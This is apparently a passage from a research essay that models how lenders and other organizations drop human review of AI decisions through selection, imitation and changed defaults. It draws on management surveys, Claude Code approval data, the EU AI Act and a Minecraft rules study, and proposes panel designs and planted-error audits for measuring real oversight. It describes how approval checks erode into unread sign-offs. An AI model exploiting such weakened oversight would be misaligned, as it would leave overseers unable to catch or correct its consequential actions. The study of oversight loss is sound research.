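In the same survey, after removing survey error, Bloom and colleagues found that 58% of the variation in scores was between firms and 42% was between plants of the same firm. So if one plant scores 0.10 above average, we would expect another plant of the same firm to score about 0.058 above average. Differences between firms accounted for 90% of the variation among firms with two plants, but about 35% among those with 150 or more. At a bank with hundreds of branches, head office's oversight policy may therefore be a poor guide to what any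 one branch does.

This resemblance comes only partly from inheritance, because plants of the same firm are often in the same industry and would be similar even if they copied nothing from each other. On the other hand, large firms operate in many industries and places, and differences between those industries and places explained more than half of the variation within firms.

Firms copy practices among their own plants, but it takes time. In India, the consultants worked in only some of the plants that certain firms owned. By 2017, those firms' other plants were using 47% of the practices, about the same as the plants that had received the help directly. Bloom and colleagues found that American firms took at least three years to significantly change an acquired plant's practices. So if a lax lender bought a strict one, the acquired branches might keep their reviews for some time.

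The evidence on spin-offs comes from law firms. Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, used annual directories to follow Silicon Valley law firms founded after 1962. Of these, 134 had founders who had left another firm in the area, the "parent" firm. He tested whether a new firm was more likely to appoint its first woman partner if its parent had had women partners for more of the parent's history.

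New firms resembled their parent firms, and the parent's history seemed to matter more than the founder's own experience. The number of years a founder had worked alongside women partners had no clear effect. Phillips attributes the resemblance to routines that founders bring with them, such as rules on working hours and promotion, but he didn't observe those routines.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Only 18 of the 134 firms had appointed a woman partner by 1996, and the model used about 30 variables to explain them. Its coefficient of 8.90 implies that if women had been partners for an extra tenth of the parent's history, the offspring's yearly chance of appointing one would be about 2.4 times as high. Taken literally, it also implies that the rate would be more than 7,000 times as high for the offspring of a parent that had always had women partners as for the offspring of one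 that never had. The study supports the idea that spin-offs inherit practices, but it doesn't provide a heritability estimate for the breeder's equation.

New law firms resembled their founders' old firms more closely when the founder had been a junior lawyer. Phillips argues that junior lawyers know few alternatives to their firm's routines, while partners often leave because they disagree with how the firm works. If the same is true of lenders, a credit director who quits because reviews are too slow will probably not bring them to her new company. Leaving them out would be a copying error biased towards less oversight.

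*A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002), an earlier study of law firms in the same region, found that firms were more likely to fail if their founders came from failing parent firms. If poor oversight contributed to a lender's collapse, its spin-offs might inherit the weakness, and selection against lax practice could continue after the lender had closed.

Franchises should be the easiest place to study inheritance, because the parent company writes down what each outlet is supposed to copy. *Reproducing knowledge* uses long-run data to compare the survival of outlets that copy accurately with that of outlets that adapt to local conditions. This comparison measures fitness rather than heritability, but differences in survival can bias estimates of heritability. If inaccurate copies close more often, the surviving outlets will resemble the original more closely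 than new outlets do, and a survey of survivors will overstate how accurately new outlets copy the original.

*The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* describes earlier research that attributes outlets' departures from the original to either misguided local adaptation or the "mindless drift of routines", and adds that some departures are side effects of trying to pass on knowledge. A branch manager who drops review because local customers want faster answers will probably drop it again if head office restores it. A manager who never learned the procedure may only need training, so the reversion rate could be much higher after drift than after deliberate adaptation.

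### Inert routines or adaptable firms

Organization theorists have long disagreed about how easily firms change. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines, which store what it knows how to do, to genes. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that established organizations are inert, and that populations change mainly as new organizations replace old ones. Phillips cites later research in which firms that disrupted their routines were more likely to fail, particularly in the short term. The opposing view is that managers notice what works and change their firms accordingly.

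If firms are inert, r and u are close to zero and oversight disappears only as fast as lax firms outgrow strict ones. With an s of 0.0065, the transition takes 675 years. The inertia that makes natural selection a good description of firms would therefore also make the loss of oversight slow, unless selection is much stronger than in the start-up data. If firms are adaptable, an industry could drop oversight within a few years, but it could also restore it about as quickly after an expensive failure.

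Reversion may get harder with time, however. A bank that dropped review last month still employs its loan officers. After ten years they will have left, and the bank will have to train new people to do work that nobody there has done for a decade. A constant reversion rate r would then be too low for organizations that dropped review recently and too high for those that dropped it long ago, and an industry could reach a point after which it could not easily go back.

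The Indian results fall between the two views. Two of the researchers had worked for a large consulting firm where people generally believed that such improvements last about three years. Before the return visit, the researchers and consultants predicted that the plants that had received help would be using 40% of the practices, and they were using 46%. Yet every one of those plants scored lower in 2017 than in 2011, so none had started the cycle of continuous improvement that some management theories predict.

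### Approval rules and habits of checking

Software can preserve and copy an approval rule more reliably than habit can. A program that won't send a loan offer until an officer clicks "approve" works the same way after the manager leaves, which is when the Indian plants lost most of their practices. A bank can also install an exact copy in a new branch. But one person can remove the rule from every branch in an afternoon, for instance by changing a default setting, whereas a habit has to fade in each branch separately.

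Judging by the mills, the rule may also last much longer than the care it is meant to ensure. Twenty plants began recording defects by type, and all were still doing so in 2017. Fourteen began analysing the records and drawing up action plans, but seven of those stopped. Recording defects had become part of the job, but using the records still depended on someone's attention. Writing a procedure down wasn't enough to preserve it either, since all seven plants that had put up written weaving procedures later took them down or let them lapse.

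Practices also lasted longer when they were closely tied to keeping the machines running. Of the 13 plants that began to monitor the reasons for machine stoppages every day, one later stopped doing so, compared with six of the 16 that began to monitor defects daily. A stopped loom produces no cloth, so the manager has an immediate reason to find out why it stopped. Review of AI decisions may be more like monitoring defects, since a bank may not find out for years that a loan it approved was bad.

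The same thing can happen to approval prompts within a single session. In Anthropic's coding test, the software kept showing permission prompts, but people caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Suppose that, over a longer period, lenders remove the approval screen at 1% a year and careful reading disappears at 8% a year, independently of the screen. After ten years, 90% of lenders would still have the screen, but only 39% would have both the screen and an officer who reads the file. A regulator who asked only about the screen would estimate that 10% of lenders had lost oversight, when 61% had.

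## Spread by imitation, experience and changed defaults

A lender can also drop human review because a rival seems to do well without it. This can happen even if the rival takes no customers, so a practice can spread through an industry without making any firm grow faster. The share of human review dropped can still follow the same S-shaped curve as if lax lenders were outgrowing strict ones.

### How copying leads to the same equation

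Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considers people who repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs and see only their own latest result and one other person's. He looks for a rule that never lowers their expected payoff, whatever the options are. The best such rule is to copy the other person only if they did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

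Suppose each lender compares its profit with that of a randomly chosen rival n times a year. If the rival earned d more, the lender adopts the rival's practice with probability λd. A strict lender picks a lax rival with probability x, and strict lenders make up 1 − x of the industry. If lax lenders earn π more on average, then

dx/dt = nλπ x(1 − x)

This is the replicator equation with nλπ, the *imitation rate* m, in place of the growth advantage s. (For x to be a share of activity, large and small lenders must be equally ready to switch, and lenders must pick rivals in proportion to their size.)

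Luck complicates individual comparisons, since a strict lender may meet a lax one that has had a bad year, or a lax lender may copy a strict one that has had a good year. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, shows that the replicator equation still holds in a very large population. Because the chance of copying is proportional to the gap in profits, switches in opposite directions offset each other, leaving only the effect of the average gap.

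How often lenders compare themselves with each other matters as much as how much they stand to gain. The probability of switching is λ times the profit gap, so λ can't exceed 1 divided by the largest possible gap. If profits range from −10% to 10% of revenue, λ is at most 1/20 per percentage point. If lax lenders earn 2 points more on average and lenders compare profits once a year, the imitation rate is at most 0.1 a year. At that rate, the transition takes 44 years. With monthly comparisons it would take less than four, although monthly profits are more erratic, so a sensible imitator would react less to each gap. In *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024), agents can switch only at random times. A lender's chance to switch might come with the annual budget or the renewal of a software contract.

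Lenders don't need to know what their rivals earn. *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?* (Weibull, 1998) describes a model by Gale, Binmore and Samuelson in which everyone has a target payoff, and anyone who falls short of it copies a random member of the population. If the targets are spread evenly over the range of possible payoffs, this again gives approximately the replicator equation, because people with the better practice fall short less often and so abandon it less often. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) lists several more copying rules that lead to the same equation.

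### Why an S-curve doesn't identify its cause

The replicator equation can therefore describe either natural selection or the imitation of successful opponents, as Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out. If lax lenders grow faster and strict lenders also copy them, the two effects add up:

dx/dt = (s + m) x(1 − x)

A curve fitted to the share that has dropped oversight gives only the combined effect of growth differences and imitation. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.5 a year, which means a transition time of 8.8 years. Lax lenders might be growing 50 percentage points a year faster than strict ones, with no imitation. Or the growth difference, s, might be only 0.0065, the earlier estimate from the start-up data, with imitation accounting for the rest.

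Records of individual lenders would distinguish these cases, because imitation counts toward the Price equation's transmission term, not its selection term. Selection would account for the whole fall in oversight in the first case and about 1% of it in the second. A regulator trying to slow the change would also need different measures in each case. In the second, offsetting the lax lenders' faster growth would do almost nothing, but publicizing their losses might do a lot, because lenders copy what they believe is profitable.

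An S-curve in adoption doesn't show that a practice is profitable. Under Schlag's rule, people respond in proportion to the gap in results, but many would copy anyone who did better, and Schlag shows that this simpler rule can spread the worse option. In an invented example, lenders that keep human oversight earn 4% of revenue every year. Lenders that drop it earn 5% in nineteen years out of twenty and lose 35% in the other, for an average of 3%. If every lender compares itself with one rival a year and copies whichever did better, the lender without oversight does better in 95% of comparisons between the two types. The log-odds of having dropped oversight then rise by 0.9 a year, and the transition takes about five years.

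Proportional imitators would produce the opposite result. A strict lender that saw a lax rival earn one point more would switch with probability 1/40. A lax lender that had just lost 35% while a strict rival earned 4% would switch with probability 39/40. Such losses are rare, but they would cause enough switches to strict lending to outweigh the switches to lax lending, so the log-odds of lax lending would fall by 0.025 a year.

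Fontanari notes that copying rules that aren't linear in the payoff gap don't produce the replicator equation. In the lender example, copying whoever did better still produces a logistic curve, because the payoffs don't depend on how many lenders are lax, but the curve's slope no longer measures the average advantage. This makes imitation more worrying than selection in one respect. A disaster that closes a lax lender always counts against its practice in the selection term, but imitators who look only at how often a practice wins can ignore how much it loses.

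### Older cases of adoption and abandonment

Imitation can be fast. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each American state. The log-odds rose by about 1.0 a year in Iowa and about half that in Alabama. Differential growth could have produced the Iowa figure only if farms with hybrid seed had expanded their acreage 2.7-fold each year relative to other farms, so nearly all of the change must have come from farmers switching seed. Hybrids spread faster where they were more profitable.

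Griliches calculated the odds relative to a ceiling, the highest share of acreage he expected hybrids to reach in each area. With a ceiling of 80%, the usual transition time is the time taken to go from 8% to 72% of acreage, and the share never reaches 90%. The share of lenders that drop oversight might also have a ceiling, if some would never drop it.

*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) followed twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. The time for half of the major firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Converting these times into log-odds requires a starting share, and the table uses an assumed share of one firm in 20, the first adopter.

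| Change | Rise in log-odds per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Continuous mining machine (half of firms in about 3 years) | 0.98 | 4.5 |
| Hybrid corn in Alabama | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| Mansfield's average innovation | 0.38 | 12 |
| By-product coke oven (half of firms in about 15 years) | 0.20 | 22 |

All of these rates are far above the values of s that the productivity studies support. Mansfield found that innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and required a smaller investment. Dropping review requires almost no investment, which suggests a rate towards the top of the table. But a lender may wait years to learn whether its unreviewed loans were bad, whereas a farmer could try hybrid seed on one field and compare the harvests that autumn. The lender's delay could make cautious lenders slower to drop review, or it could hide the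 losses until most of the industry had dropped it.

Seed and machines are also things that firms adopted, and people may object more when a firm gives up a safeguard. Two studies of abandonment are closer in that respect. Greve (1995), in *Jumping Ship*, found that American radio stations were more likely to abandon the "easy listening" format when other stations they could observe had done so. Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined how publicly listed Japanese companies retreated from permanent employment between 1990 and 1997. Economic pressure started the job cuts, but large, old and well-regarded companies resisted at first. Their resistance weakened as cuts became common, which Ahmadjian and Robinson attribute to critics being less likely to single out any one company.

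Neither study gives a rate comparable to those in the table, because Greve estimated how other stations' exits changed a station's chance of leaving, and a Japanese company that cut jobs once hadn't necessarily given up permanent employment. But the Japanese result suggests that early measurements could be misleading. Suppose the imitation rate for dropping oversight is 0.05 + 0.5x, where x is the share of lending without oversight, so the rate rises as the practice becomes respectable. When x is 10%, the rate is 0.10 a year, and an analyst who assumed it was constant would predict a transition of 44 years. The transition would take 19 years, including 13 to get from 10% to 50%.

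### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

An organization can also learn from its own record. Weibull describes a model that Börgers and Sarin studied, in which people become more likely to repeat a choice each time it pays off, by an amount that depends on the payoff. If the adjustments are small and frequent, the probabilities of each choice follow the replicator equation for a limited time. In the long run they depart from it, because each person eventually settles on a single choice, even when the alternatives pay equally well. Similarly, a lender that happened to try making decisions without review during a quiet spell might stop reviewing altogether.

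The best data on experience with AI agents come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as steadily growing trust, but adds that Claude Code then asked for approval of every action by default. Some users may have wanted more automation all along and taken a while to change the settings.

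Going from 20% to 40% raises the log-odds by 0.98. Anthropic plots the rise against the number of sessions, not the date, so the plot doesn't directly give a yearly rate. But the data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the report came out on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions reached that number within five months. If those people started at 20%, their log-odds rose by at least 2.4 a year. That is a big assumption, because 750 sessions in five months is about five a day, and such heavy users may have approved more automatically from the start.

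Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between one instruction and the next.) Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This could preserve some oversight, since an interruption can stop the agent's next action, but it does nothing about actions already taken. Many interruptions also have little to do with checking. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

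Newcomers can hide these changes in an overall average. If experienced users auto-approve 40% of sessions and an equal number of newcomers arrive who auto-approve 20%, the average falls to 30% without anyone becoming more careful. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that one reason for the decline may be that the user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

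The session data in both reports cover only interactive use, with someone present to give instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Even in interactive sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Neither report measures oversight levels.

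### Converting a growing share into a rate

According to later figures from Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing approval rule by June 2026. Such a rule approves a type of command in advance, so the agent no longer has to ask for permission. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks.

Growth of 5 points in 5 weeks is 0.01 a week. The replicator equation says that this equals the rate multiplied by x(1 − x), which is 0.495 × 0.505, or 0.25. So

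rate = 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04 a week, or about 2.1 a year

At that rate, the share would go from 10% to 90% in 2.1 years, about twice as fast as hybrid corn spread in Iowa. The rate is sensitive to rounding. It would be 1.7 a year if the share grew by 4 points every 5 weeks, and 2.5 a year if the share grew by 6 points.

A single slope can't show whether the curve is logistic. Perhaps people create a rule when they get tired of prompts, regardless of what anyone else does. The process would then be drift, with about 2% of the remaining users creating a rule each week. The share would still take 2.1 years to go from 10% to 90%, but going from 49.5% to 90% would take 19 months instead of 13. Or perhaps 30% of users would never create a rule. The log-odds measured against that 70% ceiling would then rise by 3.6 a year, but the share would never reach 90%.

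There are better reasons not to use 2.1 as the rate for organizations. The users are individuals who can each change a setting in seconds, while a lender may need the agreement of its head of credit, its lawyers and its regulator. They all use a product from Anthropic, which published the figures to explain why it was changing its default. They also work mostly on software, which is easy to test. Anthropic expects that people may be slower to stop approving individual actions in fields where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

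The measure also counts everyone who has ever created a rule, so it may not fall when people go back to approving commands one at a time. Someone with a rule for routine commands may still review the finished work, as many auto mode users do. The 2.1 is best treated as evidence of how fast individuals can give up a minor form of approval. It is probably an upper limit for organizations that make their own decisions about consequential actions.

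### When a vendor changes the default

The rates so far describe people or organizations changing one by one, but a software vendor can change thousands of them on the same day. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week.

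The effect of changing a default depends on how many people never chose a setting. Suppose that 30% of users have already stopped approving individual actions, and that three-fifths of the others have left the default alone. If the default changes to no longer require approval, the share rises from 30% to 72% in a day, which adds 1.8 to the log-odds. Gradual change would take ten months to add as much at a rate of 2.1 a year, and 36 years at 0.05 a year.

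Anthropic did not change the settings of people who had set their own default, and it may ask people who had chosen another mode whether they want to switch. Companies on its Enterprise plan had to opt in at first, and Anthropic said it would email their administrators before changing their default. An administrator can also set the default for everyone in a company. For example, Garner Health, a health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. When one administrator makes this choice for a large organization, that decision may matter more than the habits of hundreds of users.

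A default can also move organizations towards oversight. Claude Code's old default made new users approve every action, whether or not they would have chosen to. After a serious accident, a vendor could restore that setting, and every customer still on the vendor's default would get its approval prompts back.

These steps, like imitation, belong in the Price equation's transmission term. If every lender accepted the same default, selection would also have no differences to act on.

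### When the law requires oversight

Legal duties can also change practice across a whole industry. The EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act classes most AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so these duties cover AI systems that decide on mortgages.

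The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision. A lender could employ trained officers who can stop the system but review only one file in fifty, which would give it an oversight level of 0.02. The law may therefore prevent lenders from dismissing all their officers but do little to raise the share of decisions those officers review.

These duties were due to apply to lenders from August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect six days earlier postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Meanwhile, EU data protection law gives borrowers a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions of this importance.

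How much the 16-month delay for lenders matters depends on how fast they are dropping oversight. If 10% of lending had no oversight when the duties were due to start, and the log-odds rose by 0.05 a year, the share would be 10.6% by December 2027. At 2.1 a year it would be 65%, and the law would then have to make most lenders rebuild their review departments instead of making a small minority keep theirs.

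## The data needed, and how to estimate the rates

The completed study that comes closest to measuring how fast organizations drop human oversight applied the Price equation to a different kind of control, the rules that administrators set for Minecraft players.

### Rules in Minecraft communities

Minecraft players meet on servers that work as small communities. Administrators set many of a server's rules by installing plugins, programs that enforce a rule automatically. Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution*, repeatedly queried 370,000 servers between November 2014 and November 2016 to see which plugins they were running. They tracked four types of rule: administration (control over players' behaviour), information (announcements from administrators to players), communication between players, and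 economy (private property and trade). A server's trait was the share of its rules that belonged to one type, and its fitness was the growth of its membership.

For each of 23 dates, they calculated the average share of each type, weighted by membership, and the variance of that share between servers. They then fitted a straight line:

change in average share = β × variance + intercept

They interpret the slope as the strength of selection and the intercept as the strength of "stochastic forces". These include everything unrelated to growth, even an administrator's deliberate decision to remove a rule.

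For administration rules the slope was 0.117 and the intercept was −3.602, while for information rules the slope was 0.147, with no clear intercept. Communication and economic rules had no statistically significant slope or intercept. Taken at face value, servers with more top-down rules tended to gain members, while administrators tended to cut back on administration rules for other reasons. A plugin costs almost nothing to run, unlike a loan officer, so we can't infer from this whether human review slows growth. But as with the American factories that monitored production more closely, more control went with faster growth.

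The size of the coefficients is a problem. If shares run from 0 to 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25, so the fitted line for administration rules would put the change in the average share at about −3.6 on every date, which is impossible. The figures make more sense if the shares are in percent, but converting the slope to a scale from 0 to 1 then gives 11.7, about a hundred times as steep as the three invented lenders' −0.118. A server whose share of administration rules was 10 percentage points below average would have a predicted growth factor below zero. The researchers describe each point on their plot as the average share, not its change, against the variance. If they fitted the line to those points, its slope isn't a selection gradient, which could explain the problem.

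Fitting a line across dates is risky even with the right variable. Suppose that oversight has no effect on lenders' growth. In one year the variance in oversight between lenders is 0.05, and they cut their own oversight by 0.01 on average. The next year a new AI product arrives, some lenders rely on it more than others, the variance rises to 0.10 and the average cut is 0.03. A line fitted to the average change against the variance has a slope of −0.4 and an intercept of +0.01, so an analyst would wrongly find strong selection against oversight and a drift towards it. Calculating the covariance between growth and the trait separately for each period is safer, and is possible whenever the data include each organization's growth.

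Zhong, Frey and Hilbert acknowledge that a single slope for the whole period suits only a stable environment. In a second model, they separated periods when administration and information rules outgrew the other two types from periods when they didn't. They concluded that the benefit of information rules varied over time. The slope for oversight would probably vary too, for example between a quiet year and a year with a lending scandal.

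They kept 14,859 servers, or 4% of those they queried. About 220,000 were disconnected throughout, and about 75,000 didn't report all their rules. The researchers also removed about 70,000 servers that lasted less than a month, nearly half of those that were ever connected. If many of these servers failed because nobody kept order, the study left out some of the strongest selection in favour of rules. The journal version, *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, says its limitations section will address the exclusions, but that section doesn't mention them.

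The covariance also doesn't show which variable causes the other, as the researchers point out. Administration rules may attract players by making a server more pleasant, or a growing server may need more rules. Similarly, a lender may grow because it reviews less, or it may review less because its officers can't keep up with its growth.

### How fast can failures alone spread a practice?

A rougher method uses only the rate at which groups disappear. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) applied it to clans in New Guinea, where a clan that lost a war often broke up. Turchin's blog post *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that they found between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans died out in each 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7%.

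These rates limit how fast clan extinction could spread a custom. Suppose clans with the custom never die out, clans without it die out at the median rate, and the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The odds that a clan has the custom then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167) = 1.20 each generation, and the custom takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10% to 90% of clans. At the highest extinction rate it takes about 290 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. The true times would be longer, because clans with the custom would sometimes die out too.

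The same calculation can be done for companies without data on oversight. The least productive fifth of the American start-ups closed at a rate of 7.3% a year. If lenders with human review closed at that rate and lenders without it never closed, closures alone would take 58 years to complete the transition. A faster transition would require surviving lenders to grow at different rates or lenders to change their own practices.

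A limit on speed is not an estimate of the actual speed. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), two of whom had worked on the original study, note that the New Guinea records contained little information about which customs the wars favoured. They also report that most members of a defeated clan survived and joined other clans. When a lender closes, its loan officers may likewise take their habits to a rival, so a record of closures is more useful if it includes where the staff and customers went.

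Turchin adds that clans mostly fought other clans in the same language group. Whole language groups seldom disappeared, which is why the island still has more than 1,000 languages. Clan extinctions would therefore hardly affect a custom that an entire language group shared, just as the failure of some lenders can't change a national rule they all follow. Researchers need to look for selection at the level where oversight differs.

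### What to record

A single survey, however large, can't show whether oversight declined because lax organizations grew or because organizations changed their practices. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of research on competition between groups, makes this point about cooperative customs and recommends historical data and data that follow groups over time. It gives the example of Alanya, a Turkish fishing village that was overfishing in the 1970s. After a decade of trial and error, the villagers settled on a system of fishing rights that made cheating easy to detect. Someone who visited only afterwards might have wrongly concluded that villages with good rules had outcompeted the rest.

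An oversight study therefore needs a *panel*, a dataset that follows the same organizations through time.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Number of consequential AI actions, and number reviewed, at two or more dates | Oversight levels, their variance and the changes that organizations make |
| Size at each date, such as total lending | Shares and growth factors |
| Closures and mergers | Growth factors of zero, and activity that moves between organizations |
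| Founders' previous employers, or the parent company | Inheritance by new organizations |
| Accidents, lawsuits and scandals, including those at rivals | Losses from dropping review, and reasons for restoring it |
| Dates of changes in software, default settings and legal duties | Separating the effect of oversight from its causes |

Recording only the oversight level would hide why it changed. Suppose a lender's officers review all 1,000 of its AI-drafted decisions each month. If the lender starts offering small instant loans, which add 4,000 unreviewed decisions a month, its oversight level falls from 1 to 0.2, though the officers do the same work as before. The Minecraft data have a similar ambiguity, because a server's share of administration rules rises if its administrator deletes plugins of other kinds.

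The panel also needs a fixed definition of a consequential action, such as any loan decision above $5,000. Otherwise a lender could raise its reported level of oversight by reclassifying unreviewed decisions as routine.

One cheap survey could show where oversight varies before anyone pays for years of data collection. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework*, a study of California vineyards, measured 44 management practices and calculated how much of the variation in each lay between three regional groups of growers. A panel from one country is enough to compare lenders if most of the variation in oversight lies between lenders in the same country, but if most of it lies between countries, a national panel would contain little variation for selection to act on.

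### Oversight on paper and in practice

*Formal oversight* is the share of consequential actions that need a person's sign-off, and *effective oversight* is the share that a person actually examines. A study should measure both, because they can affect growth differently. A lender whose officers sign forty files an hour without reading them, instead of examining five, has already saved seven-eighths of the labour cost of careful review. If many lenders with formal oversight work this way, dropping the sign-off would add little to their growth, and a comparison based on formal rules would underestimate the advantage of giving up careful review.

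The existing figures mostly measure either formal settings or actual review, rather than both. Anthropic's count of standing approval rules covers formal settings, and Pistillo and colleagues' estimate for the leading AI companies covers actual review, but both figures include trivial actions. He and colleagues' records of pull requests are closer to what a panel needs, because they show whether a person approved each change and whether that person commented. But the lack of a comment doesn't show that the review was careless, because a reviewer may read good code carefully and have nothing to add.

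Surveys could cover more kinds of organization. Adding a few questions about AI to the US Census Bureau's compulsory survey of management practices would produce a large sample. It would be better to ask how many of the last 100 AI-drafted decisions a person opened before they took effect, and how many that person changed, than to ask "Do people review your AI system's decisions?", since almost everyone would be inclined to say yes to that. Asking two people at some of the organizations would show how reliable the answers are.

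Software logs can record how long an officer had each file open, but the officer may not have been reading it. The rate at which officers override decisions is also ambiguous, because a lender whose officers override 1% of decisions may have an excellent AI system or inattentive officers.

An auditor can avoid this problem by planting files with known errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its coding test. If officers stop 10 of 40 planted files, their estimated catch rate is 25%, with a 95% range of roughly 12% to 38%. With 400 planted files, the range would narrow to about 21% to 29%. The auditor needs to intercept any planted file the officers approve and keep the tests rare enough that officers don't start looking for them.

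### From the panel to the rates

For each year, the analyst calculates every lender's starting share qᵢ, oversight level zᵢ and growth factor wᵢ, counting closures as zero. The selection gradient β is the slope in the regression

wᵢ/w̄ = α + βzᵢ + error

with each lender weighted by qᵢ. The oversight level comes from the start of the year and the growth from the months that follow. Multiplying β by the weighted variance of oversight gives the selection term.

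The analyst then calculates the transmission term directly, as Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ / w̄, instead of treating it as the change that selection doesn't explain. With an adjustment for new lenders, the terms must add up to the observed change in average oversight. If they don't, the data contain a mistake, such as a missing lender or a merger entered twice. This easy check is one practical advantage of using an identity.

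Weighting by size is necessary for the accounting but can make β very imprecise. Suppose an industry has 1,000 lenders, of which five hold 10% of lending each and the others share the remaining half equally. Then 1/Σqᵢ² is about 20, so if growth is equally erratic at large and small lenders, the weighted slope is only about as precise as one from 20 lenders of equal size. If the effect of oversight on growth doesn't depend much on size, the analyst can also estimate it with an unweighted regression.

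When oversight is yes-or-no, the selection coefficient comes from the growth of each group's total lending:

s = ln(growth factor of lax lenders / growth factor of strict lenders)

Calculating growth from each group's total size accounts for lenders that close. Suppose that, of ten lax lenders of equal size, nine grow by 12% and one closes, while every strict lender grows by 5%. The lax group's total size grows by only 0.8%, so s is ln(1.008/1.05), or −0.041. An analyst who left out the closed lender would get +0.065 and conclude that selection favoured dropping review.

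Random errors in the measured oversight level leave the selection term right on average, because they shrink β toward zero and inflate the variance by the same factor. In the American management survey, about 55% of the variation was real. With data that noisy, a measured β of −0.020 would mean a true value of about −0.036. Multiplying the corrected β by the uncorrected variance would overstate selection by a factor of 1.8.

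With yes-or-no data, the analyst needs to know how often the records misclassify lenders. If 10% of lenders are lax and the records misclassify 5% of all lenders at random, only 68% of those recorded as lax really are. The estimate of s would then be 0.030 when the true value is 0.045.

The analyst can estimate the remaining rates by counting the lenders that drop or restore review each year. To separate drift from imitation, they can compare regions where different shares of lending are lax. Suppose that 3% of strict lenders drop review each year in regions where 10% of lending is lax, and 7% do in regions where 50% is lax. A straight line through these figures gives a yearly rate of 0.02 + 0.10x, of which drift accounts for 0.02 and imitation for 0.10x. If the reversion rate doesn't depend on what rivals do, the imitation rate m is 0.10.

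Lenders in a region may also be lax for some other shared reason, such as a lenient local regulator. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* suggests a way to check. It notes that neighbours can copy a practice they can see, such as using a radio, which requires an antenna on the boat. They can't see a good bookkeeping system, which may spread only because groups without one fail. Borrowers and rivals can tell that a lender gives instant answers, but not whether an officer who takes a day has read the file. If lenders are imitating each other, instant decisions should spread faster near other lenders that offer them, while unread sign-offs should not.

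### How many organizations it would take

The growth of individual firms is erratic, so a small advantage is hard to detect. Suppose that half the lenders in a panel are strict and half are lax, and that growth within each group has a standard deviation of σ a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of s at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/s² = 31.4σ²/s²

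firm-years, where one firm observed for one year counts as one. The table assumes that σ is either 20% or 40%.

| Advantage s per year | Transition time in years | Firm-years if σ = 20% | Firm-years if σ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0065 | 675 | 29,700 | 118,900 |
| 0.045 | 98 | 620 | 2,480 |
| 0.10 | 44 | 126 | 502 |
| 0.20 | 22 | 31 | 126 |

A lasting productivity gain of 25% would give an s of 0.045 if the one-time growth response in the manufacturing data came every year. A panel of 500 lenders could detect an advantage of that size within about five years, even in the more erratic case. Detecting the s of 0.0065 from the start-up data would require the tax records of a large country.

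These are minimum figures. If only a tenth of the lenders are lax, the study needs 2.8 times as many firm-years, because the small group limits the precision of the comparison. Several years of data on one lender provide less information than the same number of firm-years from different lenders, since a well-managed lender tends to do well every year. If a lender's growth in one year has a correlation of 0.2 with its growth in any other year, a five-year panel needs 1.8 times as many firm-years. The misclassification described above would roughly double the number again.

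Differences in closures are even harder to detect. A study needs about 7,600 firm-years to distinguish a 3% yearly risk of closure from a 2% risk, even though a difference of one percentage point would cancel many plausible gains from dropping review. If no lax lender failed in 300 firm-years, the true risk could still be as high as 1% a year.

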